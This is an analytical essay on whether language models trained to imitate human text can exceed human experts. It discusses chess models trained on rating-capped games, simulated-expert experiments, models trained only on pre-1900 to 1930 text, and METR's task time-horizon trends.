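An imitator can reach the strong grade by pooling expertise. If it answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, it will beat both of them on a mixed exam without knowing anything that neither of them knew. Cunningham's super-strong grade closes this route. Let a(q) be the right answer to question q, ā(q) the model's answer and âᵢ(q) the answer of person i. The two grades are then, in essence,

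$$\text{strong:}\quad E\big[(a(q)-\bar a(q))^2\big] \le \min_i E\big[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2\big]$$

$$\text{super-strong:}\quad E\big[(a(q)-\bar a(q))^2\big] \le E\big[\min_i (a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2\big]$$

The strong grade compares the model with the one person who does best on the whole exam, while the super-strong grade compares it with the best person on each question. Someone who believes in the strict ceiling can accept averaging and pooling, so results below the super-strong grade are hardly evidence for or against that claim. Cunningham thinks an imitator might reach the top grade by interpolating between different people's knowledge, by starting from better assumptions than people do, or by using knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

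The wording of the question may matter too. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. The model might answer as an astronomer would if asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but give a more accurate position if asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", because it would then be predicting the observation.

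In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), David Silver imagines releasing a language model in a world that believes the Earth is flat, and says that it would remain a flat-earther unless it could interact with the world. Researchers could run a similar test by training a model only on text written before a certain year and asking it about later discoveries. The old text would have to include the relevant measurements, or a failure would show only that the model lacked data.

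Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress "driven solely by supervised learning from human data is demonstrably slowing". This claim covers only pretraining and other learning from examples, so steady progress by hybrids doesn't contradict it. The timing of a slowdown can help identify its cause. If computing power stopped growing, progress would slow in every subject at about the same time. If human ability were the limit, progress in each subject would slow when models reached the level of its experts, so some subjects would slow years before others.

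The cleanest test of how much RL depends on pretraining would be to give several base models of different quality the same RL and compare the results. A single comparison couldn't separate foundation from succession, because people on both sides expect the head start from a better base model to matter less at some point. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison as they add RL, to see how quickly the head start shrinks. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argues that human data isn't harmful but that "at enough scale, it isn't significantly helpful". His example is AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, though he adds that it used much more computing power.

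In the test without verifiers, the model must be trained without a verifier, but we still need some way to find out whether it or the experts were right. The best cases are questions answered later, such as a forecast of an election or a diagnosis that a biopsy can later check, provided developers haven't already used many past cases to reward models in training.

A gap between models' performance in mathematics and in history is weak evidence by itself, because both views predict that RL will work faster where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes an earlier forecast that computers would be relatively productive where people can specify a problem and readily evaluate success. Deep learning proved that forecast wrong, but Epoch AI thinks clear specifications now matter for other reasons, such as making RL easier. Evidence for the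 practical ceiling would therefore have to show models staying near expert level in history while they continue to improve elsewhere.

Timing also matters in the comparison with experience-first systems, because Patel accepts most of Sutton's long-run forecast. He thinks a method that starts with no human knowledge will probably one day outperform everything before it. But he expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas. An experience-first system that took the lead after that would surprise neither of them. If it took the lead while hybrids were still below experts in most fields, that would be strong evidence for Sutton.

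### What can distort a result

Leading systems are hybrids, so it is hard to tell which part of their training produced their abilities. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave an estimate of mid-training's contribution in a discussion Patel hosted in September 2026. He estimated that mid-training on synthetic reasoning examples takes a model about 80% of the way to its performance after RL. Mid-training uses the prediction objective, so this could count as evidence for pretraining, but some of the gain came from an earlier model's experience if models that had already been through RL wrote the examples. Experiments that change one part of training at a time avoid this problem, unlike most comparisons between finished products.

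Because AI companies keep training details secret, outsiders often can't tell whether a higher score came from a bigger pretraining run, more RL or an exam question that was in the training data. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said language models are a bad way to do science because "we don't really know what information they have had prior". Developers can also aim at a test without meaning to. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that people take inspiration from the evaluations when they design RL training, which could help explain why models do better on tests than in real use.

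Test scores can't go above 100%, which can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a model's error rate halves every year, so its score rises from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The yearly gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If experts score 95%, progress will seem to fade at expert level, even though the error rate is still halving.

Human level on a test also depends on which expert is chosen. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Cunningham quotes its creators' finding that a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. If a test's answer key consists of people's judgements, a model loses marks when it is right and they were wrong, so the test can't detect performance above theirs.

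Human graders have the same limitation when they judge open-ended work. MIT Technology Review recalled that observers at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, until the rest of the game showed that it was a good move. An essay or a business plan may never get such a test. If graders rate a model's essays as equal to an expert's, the essays may be no better, or the graders may have missed what was better about them. Graders can also overrate an answer that is fluent but wrong. Where it is possible to wait for the outcome, it is a better measure of quality than graders' ratings.

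### Excuses to rule out in advance

Someone who believes in a ceiling can explain away almost any success by calling the system "augmented". Sutton's criticism already doesn't apply to models with RL, search or a test suite. In the 2025 interview he also said that when models generalise well, it is because researchers tried things until something worked. If a problem has only one solution, he doesn't count finding it as generalisation.

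In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they scale well until the text runs out. He may well be right, but he gave no date for when they would stop scaling well, so his claim is consistent with both continued progress and a stall.

Defenders of pretraining can reply just as conveniently that a model that failed wasn't big enough. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues only about how hard the training task is, so no actual model's failure could refute it. When readers objected in the comments, he restated his claim just as narrowly.

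Sutskever suggested to Patel in 2023 that a model could extrapolate to a person of exceptional ability "if your base neural net is smart enough". Because of that condition, any network that fails to do so can be called not smart enough.

To rule out these replies, a fair comparison has to classify each system by how it was trained and run before the results come in. A model that has learned only by prediction counts as a pure imitator, even if it checks its own work using habits it picked up from text. If a model has also had RL, or an outside program selects its answers, its success can't refute the strict ceiling. Its success can still support the foundation claim. That claim is about pretraining with something added, so calling the system "augmented" is not an objection to this evidence.

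RL counts as experience even when people built the environment. Patel, setting out the best case for Sutton, calls such environments "human furnished playgrounds" and treats them as another form of dependence on human data. By that standard, AlphaProof would be a much weaker example of learning from experience, because it trained with a proof checker that people had written. A model that learns from text first and then keeps learning from its own actions is a hybrid. This could matter for Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded with Khurram Javed, because Javed says in the podcast that he doesn't object to any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. If such a model overtook today's systems, that would be good evidence for continual learning, but it wouldn't show that starting from human text is a handicap.

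"Not enough scale" is an acceptable explanation for a model's shortfall only if performance is still improving with scale and the explanation includes an estimate of how much more scale the model needs. If pure imitators don't improve through a hundredfold increase in computing power, with suitable data to match, that counts against the no-cap claim as a forecast about real models. A forecast that says "eventually" should count only if it gives a date. People may change their forecasts, but the old ones still count. Sutskever changed his when he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and 2026 onward as an age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

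An exception counts only for results that came after someone stated it. In September 2025 Sutton set mathematics apart from the empirical world. He repeated this in the 2026 podcast, saying that in games and mathematics the program can already compute what each move or proof step does. Mathematical results from after September 2025 therefore carry less weight against him. He made the exception in reply to Patel's point about Olympiad gold medals, so it does not cover those.

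The exception also weakens Sutton's own argument. If success in mathematics is little evidence about the empirical world, then so is the success of AlphaProof, which he was still citing in the July 2026 speech that 金 reported.

### Three scores

Evidence **favours one view** if, after allowing for the distortions, it is at least three times as probable under one named claim as under a named rival. A ratio of 3 would move a reader from 50% to 75%. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it is high enough that a small change in someone's guesses won't usually reverse the score. Each score has to name both claims because the same result might favour foundation over succession but not help decide whether there is a strict ceiling.

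Evidence **favours neither** claim if the ratio lies between one third and 3. This happens when both claims predict the result, or when the distortions are too large to tell which claim makes it more likely.

A question is **not yet testable** if nobody has built the system or made the measurement it requires. Much of the comparison with experience-first systems is not yet testable. Sutton said in July 2026 that his Oak design can't be built immediately and that human-level general AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*).

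Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had published no results when FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* (2026) estimated a median date of February 2028 for its first paper, demonstration or other public result. On that forecast, both sides should expect no results in 2026. FutureSearch puts the chance of a public result by mid-2030 at about 90%, so having none by then would begin to count against the company's approach. It also gives a 33% chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments. Another win at a board game would do little to tell the two views apart, because AlphaZero has already shown that self-play works in board games.

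## Experiments where the skill in the training data is known

To find out whether a model trained only to imitate people can exceed them, researchers need to know how skilled those people were. Nobody knows this for web text, which comes from millions of writers of very different ability. Some researchers have therefore trained models on chess games between players below a set rating, or on statements from simulated experts whose errors the researchers chose. Others have used only books and newspapers printed before a scientific discovery, so that no writer in the data could have known about it.

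### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Suppose many chess players face the same position. They play the right move 60% of the time and each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. A model that predicts these players perfectly gives the right move a probability of 0.6 and each wrong move 0.1. If the model picks moves according to these probabilities, it plays exactly as well as they do. If it always picks the most likely move, it does better than any of them because it is right every time.

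Developers control this with a setting called the temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, so the right move's 0.6 becomes 0.36 and each wrong move's 0.1 becomes 0.01. The squares add up to 0.40, so the program plays the right move 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the time. At 0.25 it plays the right move 99.7% of the time, and close to zero it plays the most likely move every time.

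A low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the players, so it helps only where their mistakes differ. In a second position, suppose 60% of players make the same mistake, 30% find the right move and 10% play something else. At a temperature of 0.5 the program finds the right move only about 20% of the time, and near zero it never does, so it plays this position worse than the average person it learned from. Whether it gains overall depends on how common each kind of position is. If nine positions in ten are like the first and one is like the second, the players choose correctly 57% of the time, and the program at a temperature near zero does so 90% of the time.

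Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that an imitator needs some such adjustment in the simplest case, where each of k experts supplies an equal share of the answers to every question. A perfect imitator f̄ then answers like an even mixture of the experts, so its average reward R is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

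A program that copies people exactly can't score higher on average than the best of them, even with more data or a bigger network, because its score is an average of theirs. A program can exceed this limit by choosing the likelier answers more often than they did, which is called sampling at a low temperature. If one player always knows the best move but sometimes picks a move at random, a low-temperature model trained only on that player's games will play better than the player.

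Lowering the temperature uses only the model's own probabilities, with no reward or outside check, so the model still counts as a pure imitator. But lowering the temperature can only favor the answer that already had the highest probability. For a familiar question, that is the answer the model's teachers gave most often, so the result may be better than any one teacher's answers without being new.

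### Chess with a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on public games from the chess site Lichess, where they had about a billion games from 2023 to draw on. They trained three models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. For scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 90% against them. Each model had 50 million parameters and was trained on games written as strings of characters, with the moves followed by the result. It was not given the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board, so it had to learn from the text which moves were legal.

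The team then played each model against three weakened levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, for 300 games in all. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players up to 1300 reached about 1500. Both clearly outperformed the best players in their data, but only at low temperatures. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

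The models had a little outside help in the matches, because each could try up to five times to produce a legal move before it lost the game. This can't explain the gains at a temperature of 0.001, where all five tries would nearly always produce the same move.

The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. For the model with the 1000 cap, the team used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only about two percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but by more than five points in some positions. The model played Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. Most of its moves still differed from Stockfish's, which fits the idea that it improved by avoiding blunders.

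Zhang and colleagues think the effect vanished at the 1500 cap because stronger players' choices vary less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who often slips, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that came up more than 100 times, moves varied most with the 1000 cap, less with the 1300 cap and least with the 1500 cap. This measurement leaves out much of the game, because most positions after the opening are too rare to include.

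The models' own limits could also explain these results. All three had the same number of parameters, and none got far beyond 1500. A network of this size that plays without seeing the board may be unable to play much better than that, however strong the players in its training data are. Training larger models on the same capped games would help separate the two explanations.

The cap also makes "the best teacher" easier to beat than it would be in ordinary text, because Zhang and colleagues removed every strong player from the data. Web text includes the best experts in most fields, but ordinary writers outnumber them. Suppose nine amateurs and one master write about a hard position. The master always gives the right move, while each amateur gives it 20% of the time and the same natural-looking mistake 70% of the time. In the combined data, the right move appears 28% of the time and the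 mistake 63%, so a majority vote would pick the mistake. An imitator of this group would beat neither the master nor the amateurs in such a position.

Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network on evaluations from an engine far stronger than any person. If a network trained this way plays very well, then prediction can absorb superhuman skill from data that contains it, and a ceiling on learning from people would come from the limits of their skill rather than from prediction itself. But the network hasn't surpassed the engine, and the engine got its own skill partly from search, which Sutton would count as evaluation.

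### Combining specialists

A majority vote fails when most people share a misconception, but a model that imitates them can still do well if the people who are right about a subject write most of the text about it. For example, a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor with the opposite record, would each score 60% on an exam split equally between the two subjects. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor writes 80% of the medical text, a model that imitates this text exactly scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, on both subjects, so it outscores both people even when sampled at a temperature of 1.

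Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition that two experts a and b must satisfy for this to work:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(a)$ is how well expert a does on question x, and $g(a|x)$ is the share of the text about x that comes from a. The condition requires that, on the whole, the better expert on a question writes more about it. For the lawyer and the doctor, the value is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If both wrote equally about everything, the value would be zero and the advantage would disappear.

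To test this, Abreu and colleagues built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have been trained on these facts before. They created simulated experts, each with some correct beliefs and some false ones, and generated sentences from each expert's beliefs. They then trained language models on the sentences and had them complete the facts.

In the first experiment, the experts made independent mistakes. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right, the model got more than 80% right by always choosing the most likely answer. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

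In the second experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave each expert different specialities. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and each wrote mostly about what they knew, but it fell as the experts wrote more outside their fields. Many people online write confidently about medicine or economics without knowing much about either, so the condition that people write mostly about what they know would hold for some subjects in web text but not for others.

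### Answering questions that no teacher could

Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that none of the experts could answer. Suppose one expert knows which country a person was born in, and another knows that country's capital. Neither can name the capital of the person's birth country, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to.

The team trained a model with one billion parameters on the separate facts and up to 80,000 two-step examples in which a single expert knew both halves. They tested it on questions whose halves came from different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut that guesses from which names appear together. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Rewording the separate facts in various ways raised accuracy to 37%, and having the model write down the intermediate fact first raised it to more than 60%.

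No teacher could have given these answers, and the model produced them without any reward or outside check. But although it recalled single facts almost perfectly, it usually failed to combine two of them unless it wrote out the middle step. The answers also follow directly from the experts' combined knowledge, so anyone with both experts' notes could have worked them out. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't regard the chess result as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

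An imitator can pass Cunningham's super-strong grade by a clear margin only if it correctly answers questions that every person in the data got wrong, which is roughly what a scientific discovery is.

### Models that stop at a date

The history of science contains many questions that people could not answer at the time but whose answers are now known. For example, nobody in 1911 could state the general theory of relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. At a summit in India in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on text written up to 1911 and testing whether it could come up with the theory.

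This test doesn't work on a current model because the answer is in its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. The experiment used three pairs of explanations from the history of science and two invented pairs. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials when the real names were shown, but in only 48%, no better than guessing, when they were disguised. Relativity was an exception. The model picked it every time, even in disguise, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies it.

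Asking a modern model to pretend it lives in the past, or training it further on old books, doesn't remove what it has already learned. For this reason, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cut-off in 1840, doesn't count a fine-tuned modern model as having a cut-off. Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on only old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made GPT-1900, which has a companion model called *GPT-1905*. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest of the English models in *Introducing talkie*. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and also gives the size of Ranke-4B, a family of models built by economic historians.

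| Model | Parameters | Old text used | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | about 22 billion tokens | 1900 |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion tokens | 1905 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, 1913 to 1946 |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |

Even talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than 2% of what the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model. The text is also of poor quality, because software has to read it from scans of old pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, training on ordinary scanned text gave only 30% of the performance of training on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in summer 2026, and estimated that they could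 eventually collect well over a trillion tokens.

### Keeping later text out

The relativity test only works if the model has seen no later physics. Old books often contain newer material, such as a modern introduction, a footnote or a library's catalogue entry, and some documents are misdated. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise anachronistic phrases and removed the documents it flagged, but it missed some. Talkie-1930 could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed, and it had learned details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Better scanning software built on modern language models can make the problem worse, because it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text it transcribes.

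Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their collection, and built TypewriterLM's list of tokens from the old text alone. They then checked for remaining modern material using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. In one test, they measured the probability each model assigned to the description of an event. The models with historical cut-offs assigned lower and lower probabilities to events from around their cut-off dates onward, while a modern model did not.

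In a second test, Luo and colleagues asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The version of talkie trained for conversation gave answers that showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cut-off, and a similar version of TypewriterLM did so for 0.6%. By the same standard, their answers showed knowledge of only 53% and 20% of the events from before their cut-offs. A model that can't recall most of its training text will also fail to recall most of what leaked into it, so the low figures for later events don't prove that the text contains nothing from after the cut-off.

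Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals and other series. The archive had dated some volumes by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could carry a date before 1913. This dating error is particularly bad for the relativity test because physicists published their work in long-running journals.

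Training a model to hold a conversation gives modern material another route into it. Levine and colleagues used one current Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues limited responses to words from the old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". The base models are better for test 1 anyway, because some of talkie's later training used RL.

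### Attempts at discovery

Hla wanted a model trained on text from before 1900 to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张佳欣, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. It usually failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting them.

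The model's answer about pulses is intriguing but hard to interpret. Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed this at length, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Also, the person who picked out this answer as interesting already knew what physicists later discovered.

There are also doubts about how Hla's models were trained. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version includes some text from after 1900, which is why a stricter version exists. The card lists a final stage called "discovery RL" for the stricter version. A model trained this way would no longer be a pure imitator, and if the reward favoured the historically correct theory, the reward would leak the answer.

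We can't learn much from Hla's mostly negative result either, because such a small model would probably have failed under any of the six claims. We shouldn't expect a model that struggles with school science to work out general relativity. Luo and colleagues gave several historical models multiple-choice questions in school science. On the harder set, where guessing gives about 25%, GPT-1900's base model scored 24%, TypewriterLM 28% and talkie 36%, while a modern base model with only four billion parameters scored 52%. The questions' modern English may account for part of this gap, because rewriting a different test in 1800s style raised GPT-1900's and TypewriterLM's scores by about four points.

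The old text may also lack much of what Einstein used. About 98% of TypewriterLM's text came from books in Harvard's library, most of its tokens date from 1800 to 1900, and the collection covers only English. Einstein and many of the physicists he answered wrote in German. A model with a cut-off date also doesn't necessarily answer as if it were living at that date. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current US president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861.

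In an easier test than relativity, Levine and colleagues showed models trained on text from before 1931 a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with scale. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and changed a plus sign to a minus to make the function that decodes it.

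No one in 1930 could write Python, so the writers in the data didn't have this skill. But the examples in the prompt supplied most of it. Levine and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct, so a test program picked out the correct answers. In Sutton's account of discovery, the models supplied the variation and the test program did the evaluation.

### Would a bigger model find relativity?

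Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, thinks that today's kind of language model would fail at any size. He argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, which finds a general rule in many examples. Einstein also couldn't have deduced the theory's premises, because deduction only draws conclusions from premises already given. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have used abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and holds that language models have no mechanism for it. He grants that a modern model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's premises.

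This argument is a good reason to think general relativity is a hard test. Kepler had years of planetary positions, so a program could find his ellipses by fitting data, but Einstein had nothing comparable. The argument is weaker as a claim about what models can learn, because doctors, detectives and scientists often write down guesses at explanations, and a model that predicts their writing may learn to make such guesses itself. Zahavy shows that discovering general relativity needed abduction, but showing that prediction can't teach abduction takes an experiment.

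*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests running such an experiment without old books. Researchers could invent a world with its own hidden laws and see whether an AI system finds a simple theory of it. No text about that world exists, so the theory can't have leaked into the training data. If systems succeeded both in invented worlds and when trained only on text from before a historical cut-off, but still found no new physics, the undiscovered theories might be too complicated or impossible to test.

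Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues ran a similar experiment with simulated planets that obey Newton's laws. 张佳欣 reports that their model learned something from the planets' movements but never found the law of gravity. It behaved as if each planetary system had a different law, and each of these laws was wrong in a different way. This counts against a simple reading of the Kepler example, in which a program finds the true law because the law improves its predictions. A program can also lower its loss by learning a separate approximation for each case. The result doesn't refute the no-cap claim, since a better predictor would still have a lower loss, but it shows that good predictions don't prove that a model has found the law behind them.

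### The score on test 1

The chess and simulated-expert experiments refute the simplest argument for a ceiling, that a copy can't be better than what it copies. But the strict ceiling claim allows for averaging and pooling, so the evidence favours neither it nor the no-cap claim.

The practical ceiling gets slightly more support. The chess models finished about 450 points above a cap of 1000, about 200 above a cap of 1300 and not at all above a cap of 1500, which looks like the shrinking gains the claim predicts. Someone who believes in a practical ceiling might have given this pattern a probability of 0.8. Someone who believes there is no cap might have given it 0.5, since a fixed model size could also produce it. The ratio is 1.6, well short of 3, so the evidence again **favours neither** claim. The ratio would rise if larger models trained on the same games also stopped at 1500, but the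 evidence would begin to favour no cap if they went well past it.

Researchers can't yet use historical text to test whether a pure imitator can make a discovery that was beyond everyone in its data. The test would need a base model that has never seen the later physics, handles the science of its own period well, and has read the measurements and arguments that Einstein had. No model built so far meets all three conditions.

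## Does progress slow near expert human level?

The chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1500 stopped at about 1500, but that may have been because they were tiny. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are far larger, and in several subjects they have reached the level of skilled professionals. If learning from human text limits such models to near human level, their progress should have slowed as they reached it.

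### What a plateau would look like

Here a plateau means that improvement slows around expert level, on a scale that extends above it. Suppose chess programs gain 100 rating points a year until they reach 2700, then 20 a year, while their makers keep adding computing power at the same pace. This would be a plateau, because the best human players are rated about 2800 and the scale continues well past that. If the programs kept gaining 100 points a year until they reached 3400 and then slowed, human skill would be an unlikely cause of the slowdown.

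Scores near a test's maximum can't show whether progress has slowed, because they flatten even when ability keeps improving steadily. Mistakes in the answer key make scores flatten sooner. If 4 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 96%, and its 4 "errors" look like the limit of its ability. For example, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert re-grading of leading physics tests that found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

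Other scales have no maximum. In chess, a player who is d rating points ahead of an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, and a new program can always open up a gap over the previous best. Researchers can also measure how long a task a model can complete, in hours of human work, and can set longer tasks as models improve. Open problems lie beyond what any expert has managed, so a count of solved ones starts where human success ends. Cost per solution can keep falling after a system gets every answer right.

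These scales have weaknesses too. Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive. Open problems vary widely in difficulty, and the number solved rises when more people set models to work on them, so it is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing.

### How long earlier programs took

AI Impacts, an AI research group, has collected cases of how long programs took to move through the range of human ability. By its dates, chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any person, and Go programs took more than 30. On ImageNet, a test of identifying objects in photographs, programs went from matching an untrained person to matching a trained one in about three years.

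AI can take decades to go from beginner to champion level without slowing near the top, simply because the human range is wide. Katja Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades. A beginner might have a rating of 800 and a world champion 2800, a gap that takes 40 years to close at that rate. The programs also kept improving after they passed the best humans. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014, while the best programs have ratings above 3500 on lists based on their games against one another.

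Most of those programs didn't learn by imitation, so they show only that machines don't naturally stop at human level. ImageNet is more relevant because the networks trained on it learned from labels people chose. After practising on the categories, Andrej Karpathy got about 5% of the images wrong, with five guesses per image. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors. But several people had voted on the labels, so the networks may have gained from averaging, as the chess models did.

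Language models have crossed the human range in mathematics much faster than programs did in chess. When the MATH test came out in 2021, the best model tested got under 7% of the problems right, well below the score of a PhD student who took it. Five years later, models were answering questions that no mathematician had been able to answer.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known scale without a maximum. It estimates how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

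$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 8 hours and β equal to 1, a model would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. The hours measure the human work that a task requires, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

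METR (January 2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 110 days by November. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

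A 27-hour horizon doesn't by itself show that a model is better than an expert, because people often complete tasks that long, though they also fail at many. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's actual success rate at each length. If people finish 30% of 40-hour tasks and a model finishes 40%, the model is ahead, even though its horizon is below 40 hours. METR has given its human success rates little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. But in its November comparison, Kinniment and colleagues found that on the coding and optimisation tasks, which were part of the test, the best models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

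As models reached the level of skilled professionals on these tasks, their time horizons were growing faster than before.

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In March 2026 METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the old task set had few tasks that the model couldn't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) used this estimate to revisit her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, which she thought already looked much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to that forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better. It is above the somewhat under 20 hours she got by extending the 2019–2025 trend.

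Statistical checks support the conclusion that progress didn't slow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks. If METR did, the people who timed the easy tasks would have taken longer on the hard ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR's figures suggest.

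*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, difficulty hardly rose with length for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This makes recent progress more impressive, because models kept up their pace after passing 30 minutes.

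The main objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for the best models of 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

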